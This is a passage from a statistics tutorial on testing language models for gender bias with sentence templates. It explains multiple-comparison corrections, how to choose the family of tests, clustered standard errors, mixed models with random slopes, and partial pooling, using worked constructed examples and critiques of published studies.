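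Researchers can also choose among measures of bias. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes this from searching for a favourable result within one measure, which is an ordinary problem of multiple comparisons. Switching between measures is a separate problem because they define fairness differently and may disagree for good reasons. *Fair Enough* (2021) counted between 16 and 45 measures in each of three software toolkits and found that they often disagreed markedly.

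Researchers can also undercount their tests without searching for a favourable result. In another experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to judge whether a user's answer was correct and compared female with male users. They applied no correction for multiple comparisons because there was only one pair of personas, but they ran more than one test, since they repeated the comparison for several models and for both correct and incorrect answers. In every significant gap, the models accepted women's answers more often, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

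The best protection is to report every test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which is about using language models to label texts, recommends publishing p-values and effect sizes for every model and prompt tried. For a template test, that means reporting the mean gap, its standard error and the p-value for every template, including the abandoned ones.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, is less reliable here than in a clinical trial. A template test may take only minutes, so a researcher can try dozens of wordings in private and then register the one that gave the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* therefore proposes registering the analysis for the next language model, which nobody can have tested yet.

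## Which correction should be used, and over which tests?

A researcher who wants to claim that particular templates show a gender gap should use the Holm correction, or Westfall–Young if the templates share their person pairs. If the goal is a longer list and a few false positives are acceptable, Benjamini–Hochberg detects more gaps. In either case, the correction has to cover every test that could have produced the claim, and it can't fix individual tests that are invalid.

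### Ten constructed p-values

Suppose a researcher tests ten templates and gets the made-up p-values below, listed in order of size. Seven are under 0.05. The other columns give the cut-offs that three of the corrections set for each p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
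| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Gaps found | 7 uncorrected | 3 | 6 | 2 |

**Bonferroni** applies the same cut-off, 0.05/10 = 0.005, to all ten tests, and two gaps are significant. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. Ten tests at 0.005 produce at most 0.05 false positives on average, and the probability of at least one cannot exceed that average. This holds for any dependence between the tests.

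**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. Here the fourth p-value, 0.009, is above 0.05/7, so Holm finds three gaps. To see why the rising cut-offs are safe, suppose four of the ten templates have no gap. When Holm reaches the first of these four, it has passed at most six others, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four p-values is that small is at most 5 per cent. Holm therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, however the tests depend on one another, and never finds fewer gaps.

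**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the gaps declared significant. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10, then declares a gap in the k templates with the smallest p-values. Here the sixth smallest p-value, 0.024, is below its cut-off of 0.030 and no later one passes, so the method declares six gaps. At a cut-off of 0.030, ten templates produce at most 0.3 false positives on average, which is 5 per cent of six. The proof that the method controls the false discovery rate requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. Templates with shared words are usually positively correlated, but the proof does not cover every set of positively correlated two-sided tests. Correlation also makes the actual share of false positives less predictable.

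**Benjamini–Yekutieli** works under any dependence between tests. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 and finds only two gaps here. Holm finds three and gives the same guarantee, because the expected share of false positives can never exceed the chance of having any. With 47 tests the divisor rises to 4.44, so Benjamini–Yekutieli finds more gaps than Holm only when many templates have small p-values.

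**Westfall–Young** also controls the family-wise error rate, but it estimates the dependence between tests from the data. The researcher swaps the female and male labels in randomly chosen person pairs, making the same swaps in every template, and records the largest absolute t value across the templates. After thousands of repetitions, the corrected p-value for the template with the largest observed absolute t value is the share of repetitions in which the recorded value was at least as large. The procedure then drops that template and repeats the comparison for the next one. It assumes that real gaps in some templates do not change how the results for the others vary together.

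The Westfall–Young result depends on the correlation between the tests as well as on the ten p-values. If the test statistics were normally distributed and independent, Westfall–Young would find three gaps, like Holm. With a correlation of 0.8 between any two, the first cut-off would be about 0.012 instead of 0.005, and Westfall–Young would find four gaps. The fifth p-value, 0.018, would be slightly above its cut-off of about 0.016.

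Westfall–Young has another advantage when there are few person pairs. With ten pairs, the smallest possible p-value in a sign-flip test is 0.00195. The Bonferroni cut-off for 47 templates is 0.00106, so neither Bonferroni nor Holm could find any gap. Westfall–Young compares the strongest template with the strongest one in each relabelling, so its corrected p-value can be as low as 0.00195.

### The cost in power

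A test with 80 per cent power at the 0.05 level has about 50 per cent power at 0.05/10 and 32 per cent at 0.05/47. Restoring 80 per cent power at 0.05/47 takes slightly more than twice as many independent pairs.

Accounting for the correlation between tests recovers less of this loss than one might hope. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations in which 3 to 20 models answer the same questions and a researcher compares every pair of models. The table shows the results for continuous scores. The false positive column comes from simulations in which all the models were equally good, and power is the chance of distinguishing the best model from all the others.

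| Correction | Chance of at least one false positive | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than they need to be, especially with many comparisons. With 20 models (190 pairs), their false positive rate fell to 2.3 per cent, while Westfall–Young stayed at 4.8 per cent. But Westfall–Young gained only about one percentage point of power over Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg gained five points because it controls a weaker error rate. Its false positive rate of 3.5 per cent covers only the case where no differences exist, so it does not show that the method controls the family-wise rate.

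Resampling can also produce too many false positives in small samples. On yes-or-no data with 50 questions, Westfall–Young's false positive rate was 6.9 per cent. Romano–Wolf, a similar method that Arawjo recommends for 30 or more questions, reached 7.8 per cent on real yes-or-no data with ten questions. For fewer than 30, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if models A and B are equal and B and C are equal, A and C must be equal. A gap in one template does not logically imply anything about the gaps in others, so for templates Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

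The simulations compare models rather than templates, and comparisons that share a model are correlated differently from templates that share words. Westfall–Young could help more with close rewordings of one template, because their results may be almost identical.

### Matching the error rate to the claim

The ten p-values support different claims, and each claim needs a different kind of protection.

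| Claim | Error to limit | Procedure | Result for the ten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one template has a gap | Making the claim when none has | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10 | Supported |
| These particular templates have a gap | Any false positive among them | Holm or Westfall–Young | Three templates |
| Most templates on this list have a gap | A large share of false positives | Benjamini–Hochberg | Six templates |
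| Every template has a gap | Making the claim when one has none | Test each at 0.05, without correction | Not supported |

The last claim, that every template has a gap, needs no correction because every test has to be significant. If any template has no gap, its test will be significant at most 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5 per cent. But this requirement lowers power. Ten independent tests with 80 per cent power each would all be significant only 11 per cent of the time.

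The false discovery rate is an average over many studies, so even when it is at most 5 per cent, more than 5 per cent of a particular list can be false positives. However, half or more of the list can be false positives in at most 10 per cent of studies.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee applies to the whole list of findings, not to a part of it. Suppose a researcher uses it and finds gaps in 30 templates, 29 with higher scores for male sentences and one with higher scores for female sentences, then writes an article about the exception. That exception may well be a false positive, since one in 30 is well within the expected error rate. A claim about a single template chosen after seeing the results needs control of the family-wise error rate.

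### Choosing the family

The family should include every test that could have supported the claim, whether or not the researcher reports it. Correcting for the number of systems therefore does not account for the number of templates. At Kiritchenko and Mohammad's threshold of 0.05/438, their 219 gender tests would produce at most 0.025 false positives on average. Testing each of the eleven templates separately at the same threshold would raise that maximum to 0.275. Seshadri and colleagues used one model and 47 templates, so correcting for the number of models would have changed nothing.

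The family of tests also affects each correction differently. Suppose the researcher in the constructed example adds ten more templates. The table shows how many of the original ten still have a significant gap.

| Added templates | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ten with obvious gaps (p below 0.0001) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Ten without a sign of a gap (p above 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

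With Benjamini–Hochberg, adding ten obvious gaps makes it easier for doubtful ones to pass, because a longer list of findings can contain more errors at the same rate. A researcher could exploit this by adding templates that are certain to show a gap. Holm passes the obvious gaps first and then corrects the rest as if they were the whole family. Holm was therefore a good choice for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which applied it at the 0.01 level over all its tests and models, including tests of whether models associate flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.

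Each claim can have its own family of tests, instead of one family for the whole study. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran 21 experiments on Google's ads with simulated users and applied the Holm correction separately to each property they investigated. Five experiments concerned gender. In one, users with a male profile saw ads for a coaching service for highly paid jobs far more often than users with a female profile. Correcting for the five gender tests raised the p-value from 0.0000053 to 0.0000265, and correcting for all 21 would have raised it to about 0.0001. The other four gender experiments had no significant results.

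The choice of family mattered more for another result. The researchers ran eight experiments to test whether visiting websites on sensitive topics changed a user's ads but not the interests that Google displayed to the user. One experiment had a p-value of 0.0075, which became 0.03 when corrected within this family of eight. Corrected over all 21 experiments, it would have been at least 0.105. The smaller family is defensible because the claim concerns this one property. A reader interested in whichever of the 21 experiments succeeded would need the larger family.

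Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) built *Q-Pain*, a set of medical cases in which a patient should receive pain medication. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whether to give the medication in 50 such cases, and described the patient as a woman or a man of one of four races. They compared the probability of a refusal between each pair of the eight groups, using 28 paired t-tests. Nineteen tests had p-values below 0.05, and 13 were still significant after a Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold to about 0.002. Only four of the 28 tests compare women and men of the same race. The gaps below are the probability of refusal for women minus that for men.

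| Race | Gap, in percentage points | p-value | Significant after correction for 28 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.7 | Between 0.002 and 0.05 | No |
| Black | 1.2 | Below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Hispanic | 1.4 | Below 0.0001 | Yes |
| White | 0.5 | Between 0.002 and 0.05 | No |

If the researchers had planned to study only gender, the family would have been these four tests. Judging by the published confidence intervals, all four gaps would then have been significant after Holm correction. But a researcher who ran 28 tests and chose this family after seeing the results could not rely on that correction.

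Correcting within small families of tests can also leave the whole study with more errors than its stated rate suggests. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations of rejected loans, denied promotions and similar decisions, then compared the accuracy, content and tone of the explanations between social groups. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.05 level within batches, each limited to one dataset, one model, one characteristic such as sex, and one type of measure. Some comparisons used even smaller batches.

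These definitions allow up to 880 batches. In a batch with no real differences, Benjamini–Hochberg has up to a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. If there were no real differences anywhere, an average of up to 44 batches would contain a false positive, compared with the 59 findings the study reports. The true number of errors should be much smaller, because many measures hardly varied and so had little chance of producing a false positive. A second test also supports some of the findings. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their predicted school results (corrected p = 0.011). When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else, the tone became less positive by about the same amount (p = 0.002).

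Correcting within each batch is reasonable if readers want to know about one model and one dataset at a time. But Van den Bulck and colleagues also conclude that significant disparities occur in all datasets and models. That conclusion draws on all the batches, so it needs a correction across them.

A researcher can avoid some of the loss of power by fixing the order of the tests in advance. For example, they could run one pooled test at 0.05 and test individual templates with Holm only if the pooled test is significant. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5 per cent, and the pooled test keeps its full power. But gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the pooled test, in which case the researcher would not test the templates individually.

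### The case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that researchers should not routinely correct for multiple comparisons. Corrections protect against the possibility that chance explains everything in the data, which Rothman considered a poor assumption to start from when studying nature. They also make real effects easier to miss, and Rothman thought it better to follow some false leads than to overlook important findings.

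This argument has some force for template tests. A language model is unlikely to have a mean gap of exactly zero in every template, so a guarantee for that situation may seem irrelevant. Missing a gap can also do more harm than investigating one that turns out to be false. Corrections also have the odd consequence that a p-value of 0.004 for one template is significant if the researcher tested ten templates but not if they tested 20, although the template's data are identical.

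Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in 1991, in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful*. They accepted his advice when the aim is only to report and interpret data, but not when researchers also have to make decisions. For decisions, they recommended methods that pull extreme estimates towards the rest, as the multilevel models discussed below do for templates.

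Corrections are still useful if no gap is exactly zero. When the true gap is tiny, about half of the significant results have the wrong sign, and a stricter threshold makes these errors rarer. It may seem odd that the correction depends on the number of tests, but this accounts for selection. Picking the best of 20 results gives chance more opportunities to produce a strong one than picking the best of ten, even if the chosen result's own data are the same.

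Rothman's position is therefore reasonable for an exploratory audit that reports the gap, standard error and uncorrected p-value for every template. Readers can then apply any correction they like. The position is much weaker for an audit that highlights the most striking templates or uses significance to decide which models pass.

### Correction cannot repair an invalid test

All the corrections assume that each p-value is valid. The t-test on 220 related gaps in the earlier constructed example violates this assumption, because its false positive rate is 55 per cent at the 0.05 level. Lowering the level to 0.05/47 raises the cut-off from 1.97 to 3.32 naive standard errors, but that is still only about one correct standard error. If the mean is normally distributed, the false positive rate is still about 32 per cent.

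With 47 such tests and no real gaps, Bonferroni would therefore allow about 15 false positives on average instead of the intended 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg would allow about 23 if the tests were independent. Even a threshold of 0.05/438 would leave each test with a false positive rate of about 24 per cent. Bringing that rate down to 5 per cent would require a significance level below one in a billion. Benjamini–Yekutieli does not help either, because it accounts for dependence between tests but not among the gaps within a test.

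May and colleagues' study shows how a correction can even favour doubtful results. They examined seven sentence encoders, which turn sentences into lists of numbers, and measured whether women's and men's names were closer to different sets of words, such as career words and family words. They tested both single words and simple template sentences, such as "This is Katie". Of the 56 gender results in their main table, 19 were significant at the 0.01 level before the Holm correction and six afterwards.

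All six came from the template sentences. Three results from the single-word tests of names and careers, with effect sizes between 1.78 and 1.84, were no longer significant after correction, while a sentence version with an effect size of only 0.83 remained significant in another encoder. This may be partly because the sentence tests had more data. But their permutation test regrouped the sentences individually, so it counted "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" as separate evidence although they share a name. This probably made the p-values for sentences too small, which would have helped the sentence tests pass the correction.

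A correction also doesn't change the null hypothesis, even if it is the wrong one for the claim. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to attribute people's successes and failures to effort, ability, luck or task difficulty. In a revised analysis, they reported the results of 2,940 t-tests before and after correction.

| Correction | Significant tests | Share |
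|---|---|---|
| None | 2,412 | 82% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2,391 | 81% |
| Holm | 2,015 | 69% |

Benjamini–Hochberg removed only 21 results because its cut-off approaches 0.05 when most tests are significant. But each test checked whether a model preferred internal explanations (effort and ability) or external ones (luck and difficulty) for one group in one setting. If a model preferred internal explanations equally for women and men, both tests could be significant without any gender gap. To find a gap, the researchers would have to test the difference between women and men, then correct those p-values.

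For templates, the Westfall–Young correction with swaps of whole person pairs accounts for dependence within and between tests, because the relabelled data preserve both. Its corrected p-values are valid for the chosen emotion words.

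## Is one analysis over all templates better than many separate tests?

One analysis over all templates is better for a claim about a whole kind of sentence. It tests the average gap once, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and it estimates how much the gap varies between templates. But it works only if its standard error includes this variation, which the pooled paired t-test and some mixed models leave out. Separate tests still make sense for claims about particular templates.

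### One mean gap per template

The simplest method is to average the gaps within each template and run a t-test on the averages. Suppose seven templates have mean gaps (female minus male) of 0.012, 0.009, 0.015, 0.004, 0.011, −0.002 and 0.007. Their mean is 0.008 and their standard deviation is 0.0057, so the standard error is 0.0057 / √7 = 0.0021 and t = 3.74. With 6 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.0096 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.013. A sign-flip test on the seven averages gives a p-value of 4/128 = 0.031.

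Suppose that each average comes from 220 independent gaps with a standard deviation of 0.03. A pooled paired t-test on all 1,540 gaps has the same mean of 0.008, but its standard error is only 0.0008, so t = 10.3. This is pseudoreplication again, because gaps from one template share that template's lean. If the average gap over all similar templates were zero and templates varied this much, the pooled test would be significant about 48 per cent of the time, compared with the intended 5 per cent for the test on the seven averages.

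Seven separate tests with a Holm correction would find a gap in five of these templates. That result is sound for those five templates, but it gives little evidence about whether a new template would show a gap.

Unlike the pooled test, the test on averages gives every template the same weight. This includes the neutral templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, whose averages would be noisier because each template has only 11 pairs.

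### A real average gap and a new template without one

The confidence interval describes the average over many similar templates. The range for a single new template, tested in the same way, is the prediction interval:

mean ± 2.45 × s × √(1 + 1/7)

Here s is the standard deviation of the seven averages, and 2.45 is the cut-off for t with 6 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root accounts for the spread of individual templates, and the 1/7 for the uncertainty about their mean. The interval runs from about −0.007 to 0.023. On these data, a new template would have about a 12 per cent chance of a gap below zero.

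More templates would narrow the confidence interval a lot and the prediction interval only a little. With 1,000 templates and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would run from 0.0076 to 0.0084, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.003 to 0.019. The average gap would clearly be above zero, although about 8 per cent of templates would show a gap in the opposite direction. Someone who wants to know whether a system favours one gender overall needs the confidence interval, while a company that plans to use one fixed prompt needs the prediction interval or, better still, a test of that prompt.

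### Clustered standard errors

A researcher can also keep all the individual gaps and correct the standard error. Clustered standard errors allow observations within a cluster, such as a template, to be related, and assume only that the clusters are independent. For paired differences, Miller's formula amounts to subtracting the overall mean from every gap, adding up these deviations within each cluster, and summing the squares of the cluster totals. The standard error is the square root of that sum, then divided by the number of gaps. Unrelated deviations within a template mostly cancel out, but if the template's gaps all fall on the same side of the overall mean, their deviations add up and the standard error grows.

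The correction can be large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on exam-style tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

But with only a few clusters, the formula gives too small a result. For the seven constructed templates, it gives 0.0020 instead of 0.0021, because it divides by the number of templates, while the t-test divides by one less than that number. Miller's confidence intervals also use the large-sample cut-off of 1.96 instead of 2.45. Together, these differences raise the false positive rate with seven templates from 5 to about 12 per cent.

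Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, deal with this problem by using the t distribution. They studied whether language models share human illusions about how long events last, using 6,684 pairs of short stories generated from 115 templates. They clustered the standard errors by template and made a small-sample adjustment for illusions with fewer templates. They point out that their effective sample size is smaller than the number of stories suggests.

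The choice of cluster also limits how far the results generalize. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked eleven language models to judge descriptions of people in four tasks, such as rating whether a worker's wage is fair. They collected 200 answers for each version of a prompt and clustered by description, so repeated answers did not count as separate evidence. But all the descriptions in a task follow the same pattern, so each task is in effect one template. Clustering by description therefore supports claims about other descriptions of the same form, but not about descriptions that present the worker in a different way.

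### Templates and words together

So far, the calculations have left out the person pairs, whose peculiarities shift all seven averages together if the same eleven pairs fill every template. Suppose that the researcher also averages the gaps for each person pair over all templates, and that these eleven averages have a standard deviation of 0.02. Their standard error is 0.02 / √11 = 0.0060. Combining the two sources gives

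√(0.0021² + 0.0060²) = 0.0064

and t falls from 3.74 to 1.25, with a p-value of about 0.24. The seven templates support a claim about new templates with the same person pairs. They do not support a claim about new templates with new person pairs.

Psychologists of language faced the same problem in experiments that compared people's reactions to different sentences. The usual analysis tested only whether a result would hold for other people. In 1973, Herbert Clark argued that the sentences were a sample too, and that an effect could come from the few a researcher happened to choose. He proposed a test, min-F′, that adds the two sources of variation in essentially the way shown above. The test slightly overestimates the uncertainty, because both standard errors include the same leftover noise.

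Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated the usual tests and found that, in extreme cases, ignoring one source of variation made false positives at least ten times as frequent as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, made the same argument about studies in which participants respond to photographs of faces. A result from twelve faces may not hold for other faces, however many participants see the twelve. If the analysis ignores this variation between faces, the false positive rate can exceed 50 per cent under realistic conditions. They recommended mixed models with crossed random effects, which estimate both sources of variation at once. "Crossed" means that every participant sees every face, just as every person pair appears in every template.

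### Random intercepts and random slopes

A mixed model combines fixed effects, which are the same in every sentence, with random effects, which vary between templates or words. For a template test, a full model of the score is

score = overall level + template level + person-pair level + word level
+ gender × (mean gap + template's deviation + person pair's deviation + word's deviation) + residual

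Gender is coded as ½ for the female sentence and −½ for the male one, so the mean gap is female minus male. The levels in the first line are random intercepts, which allow some templates to score higher than others for both genders. The deviations in the second line are random slopes for gender, which allow the gap itself to vary.

Subtracting the male score from the female score removes the whole first line:

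gap = mean gap + template's deviation + person pair's deviation + word's deviation + difference between residuals

Random intercepts therefore remove only differences that pairing has already removed. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), a later review by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, shows this for the paired t-test, which is a mixed model with a random intercept for each participant. The standard error of the difference includes variation in the slopes but not in the intercepts.

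If every sentence has a partner, the researcher can skip the scores and fit a simpler model to the gaps. In the notation of the statistics program R, it is

gap ~ 1 + (1 | template) + (1 | person_pair) + (1 | emotion_word)

Each term in brackets is formally a random intercept, but because the outcome is already a gap, it acts as a random slope for gender. If each person pair appears with several words in each template, the model also needs a term for the combination of template and person pair, since "my wife" may have an unusual effect in only one template.

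Leaving out the slopes greatly increases the rate of false positives. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) simulated experiments in which 24 participants respond to 12 or 24 items under two conditions. Their paper, *Random effects structure in mixed-effects models*, is the draft of an influential article published in 2013 as *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. In a template test, the items would be templates, the participants would be person pairs and the conditions would be genders. The table shows how often each analysis found an effect at the 0.05 level when there was none, in 100,000 simulated experiments per setting.

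| Analysis | 12 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Min-F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Mixed model with all random slopes | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Separate tests on participant averages and item averages, both significant | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Mixed model that adds slopes only if they improve the fit (items first) | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| Test on participant averages only | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Mixed model with random intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% |

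The model with only random intercepts did worse than the old method of averaging over the items, and adding items made it worse. These rates depend on how much the effect varied in the simulations, and would be lower if templates had nearly equal gaps. The third row suggests a simple check for template tests: require significance both across template averages and across person-pair averages. In the constructed example, t = 3.74 across template averages but only 1.33 across person-pair averages, so the gap would fail this check.

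The full model also detected real effects more often than min-F′. With 24 items, its power was 61 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for min-F′.

### A mixed model for personality traits

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, applied mixed models to template tests of gender. They objected that earlier studies treated all templates as equal and ignored the variation between them. They tested whether seven language models that predict hidden words associate nine groups of positive traits, such as empathy and extroversion, more with men or with women. The models were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the smaller DistilBERT.

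The researchers combined six templates with trait words and 94 pairs of gendered words. For each sentence, they hid the gendered word and recorded the probability that the model assigned to it. They divided this by its probability when the trait was hidden too, which corrects for a general preference for one gender, and took the logarithm. The gap in this study is male minus female, so a positive number means that the model associates the trait more with men. Their formula is

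score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

Each sentence also has a weight equal to the inverse of its pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the sentence's words. For BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has 13.8, so the first counts almost eight times as much.

Shrestha and colleagues first applied the method to two earlier studies of BERT.

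| Words tested | Original gap | Gap from the mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 professions with a balanced workforce | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 20 professions with mostly women | −1.18 | −0.83 |
| 20 professions with mostly men | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 104 gender-neutral nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The agreement shows that the model estimates the average gap sensibly, but any reasonable average of the same sentences should give a similar gap. The agreement does not test the standard errors, which are the reason for using a mixed model.

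The standard errors are the weak point because the formula has random intercepts but no random slope for gender. It lets some templates have higher scores than others but assumes that the gender gap is the same in all of them. The paper names Welch's t-test as its significance test, and that test has no term for variation between templates.

The study's results contradict the assumption of equal gaps. Four of the six templates are direct, meaning they contain the word "personality", as in "My father possesses a cautious personality". The other two are indirect, such as "My mother is cautious". The table gives the gaps for BERT-large.

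| Trait | Indirect templates | Direct templates | All six | Largest possible t across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.72 |
| Order | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Resourcefulness | 2.06 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 2.01 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Extroversion | 1.60 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 2.81 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3.66 |
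| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 2.18 |
| Openness | 1.69 | −0.22 | 0.35 | 1.03 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the t value that a test on six template averages would give if both indirect templates had exactly the first gap and all four direct templates had the second. Any differences between templates of the same type would make t smaller. With 5 degrees of freedom, t has to reach 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level. Shrestha and colleagues report a bias over all six templates for every trait except openness, but six of these eight traits could not reach that threshold. The calculation is approximate because the published gaps are weighted averages. Still, the six templates provide much weaker evidence of a general gap than thousands of sentences seem to.

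An average of 0.99 for empathy also describes neither type of template well. Shrestha and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of template strongly affects the result is more useful. It is less clear why the choice matters, because three of the four direct templates also contain a second gendered word, such as "her", which the researchers had to hide, so the two types differ in more than the word "personality". Even if the labels "direct" and "indirect" had no connection with the gap, the two templates with the largest gaps would both be indirect one time in 15. The contrast appears in all nine traits, but they were all tested with the same templates, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

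The model has no term for the gendered words either. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the 94 word pairs with seven common ones, such as daughter and son, BERT-large's gap for empathy fell from 0.99 to 0.39 and its gap for extroversion from 0.71 to 0.11. Six of the nine gaps fell by more than half. Changes this large suggest that the gap varies considerably between word pairs, although the researchers call the method "slightly sensitive" to the choice of words. A random slope for template alone would therefore not be enough.

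The weights reduce the influence of sentences that hardly anyone would write, which brings the result closer to normal language. But they come from the model under test. If it strongly associates women with caring, it will rate "My mother is caring" as natural and give that sentence more weight, which could exaggerate the association. The weights also differ between models, so part of the difference between two models' gaps may come from the weights.

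Shrestha and colleagues also grouped sentences by pseudo-perplexity to analyze conscientiousness in RoBERTa-large. They found significant gender gaps mainly below 20 and conclude that the bias is visible mainly in common sentences. But the groups above 20 contained fewer sentences, so lower statistical power could explain part of the pattern.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared stereotypes in six languages and included a random effect for each prompt because the same prompts recurred in every language. This accounts for some prompts having generally higher scores than others. If the difference between languages also varies from prompt to prompt, the model needs a random slope for language as well.

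Bao and Srikumar used a single analysis over all templates to compare people with language models. For each template, they estimated one intercept for people and another for language models, and they allowed the two intercepts to correlate, so the difference between the groups could vary by template. Language models chose the answer predicted by the psychological literature 17 percentage points more often than people did, with an interval from 12 to 21.

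### How many templates a random slope needs

Adding the missing slope to a study with six templates is hard to do well, because the model has only six values from which to estimate how much the gap varies between templates. If those values follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate.

The estimated slope variance can be zero even when the true gaps differ between templates. Suppose the true gaps vary between six templates as much as random noise within the templates makes their averages vary. In about 22 per cent of studies, the averages will then vary less than expected from noise alone. The software will report a slope variance of zero, and the analysis becomes the model without slopes.

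Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, criticise the rule of always including every possible slope. They accept that a model with only random intercepts can produce too many false positives, but show that needless slopes reduce power. They recommend choosing the random effects that the data support.

This advice suits a large experiment better than a study with six templates, because so few templates can rarely show that a slope is needed. Barr and colleagues illustrate the danger with an experiment on a single participant. A researcher using a selection procedure would find no evidence that participants differ, drop the random effects and conclude that the result holds for everyone. The full model could not be fitted, which is the right outcome. For the same reason, a researcher with six templates should include the variation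 between them in the model even if a test of that variation is not significant.

The t-test on template averages is a good choice for so few templates. Its high cut-off accounts for the poorly estimated spread, and it doesn't require fitting a model. Its weakness is low power when there are few templates. If the true mean gap is 0.005 and template averages have a standard deviation of 0.0057, power is about 40 per cent with six templates and about 80 per cent with twelve. A researcher who cannot write more templates can treat the six as fixed and report a separate gap for each, without claiming anything about other templates.

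### Partial pooling

A mixed model can also improve the estimate for each individual template. If one template has a much larger gap than the rest, part of the difference is probably luck, so the model pulls its estimate towards the overall mean. This is partial pooling, or shrinkage:

pooled estimate = overall mean + w × (template's gap − overall mean)

The weight w is the variance of the true gaps across templates, divided by the sum of that variance and the template's squared standard error. It is close to 1 when the template's own data are precise and close to 0 when they are noisy.

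Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that multilevel models often make separate corrections unnecessary. These models use partial pooling, which pulls each template's estimate toward the overall mean, whereas a correction such as Bonferroni leaves an exaggerated estimate unchanged and requires stronger evidence. If none of 47 templates has a gap, their observed gaps will differ about as much as we would expect from noise alone. The model will then estimate little or no true variation and pull all 47 estimates close to an overall mean near zero.

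The seven constructed templates are an example where the overall mean is not near zero. Suppose each template's gap has a standard error of 0.004. The observed gaps have a variance of 0.000032, of which noise accounts for 0.004² = 0.000016. The other half is the estimated true variance, so w = 0.5.

| Observed gap | t | Significant after Holm | Pooled estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
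| 0.015 | 3.75 | Yes | 0.0115 | 0.0056 to 0.0174 |
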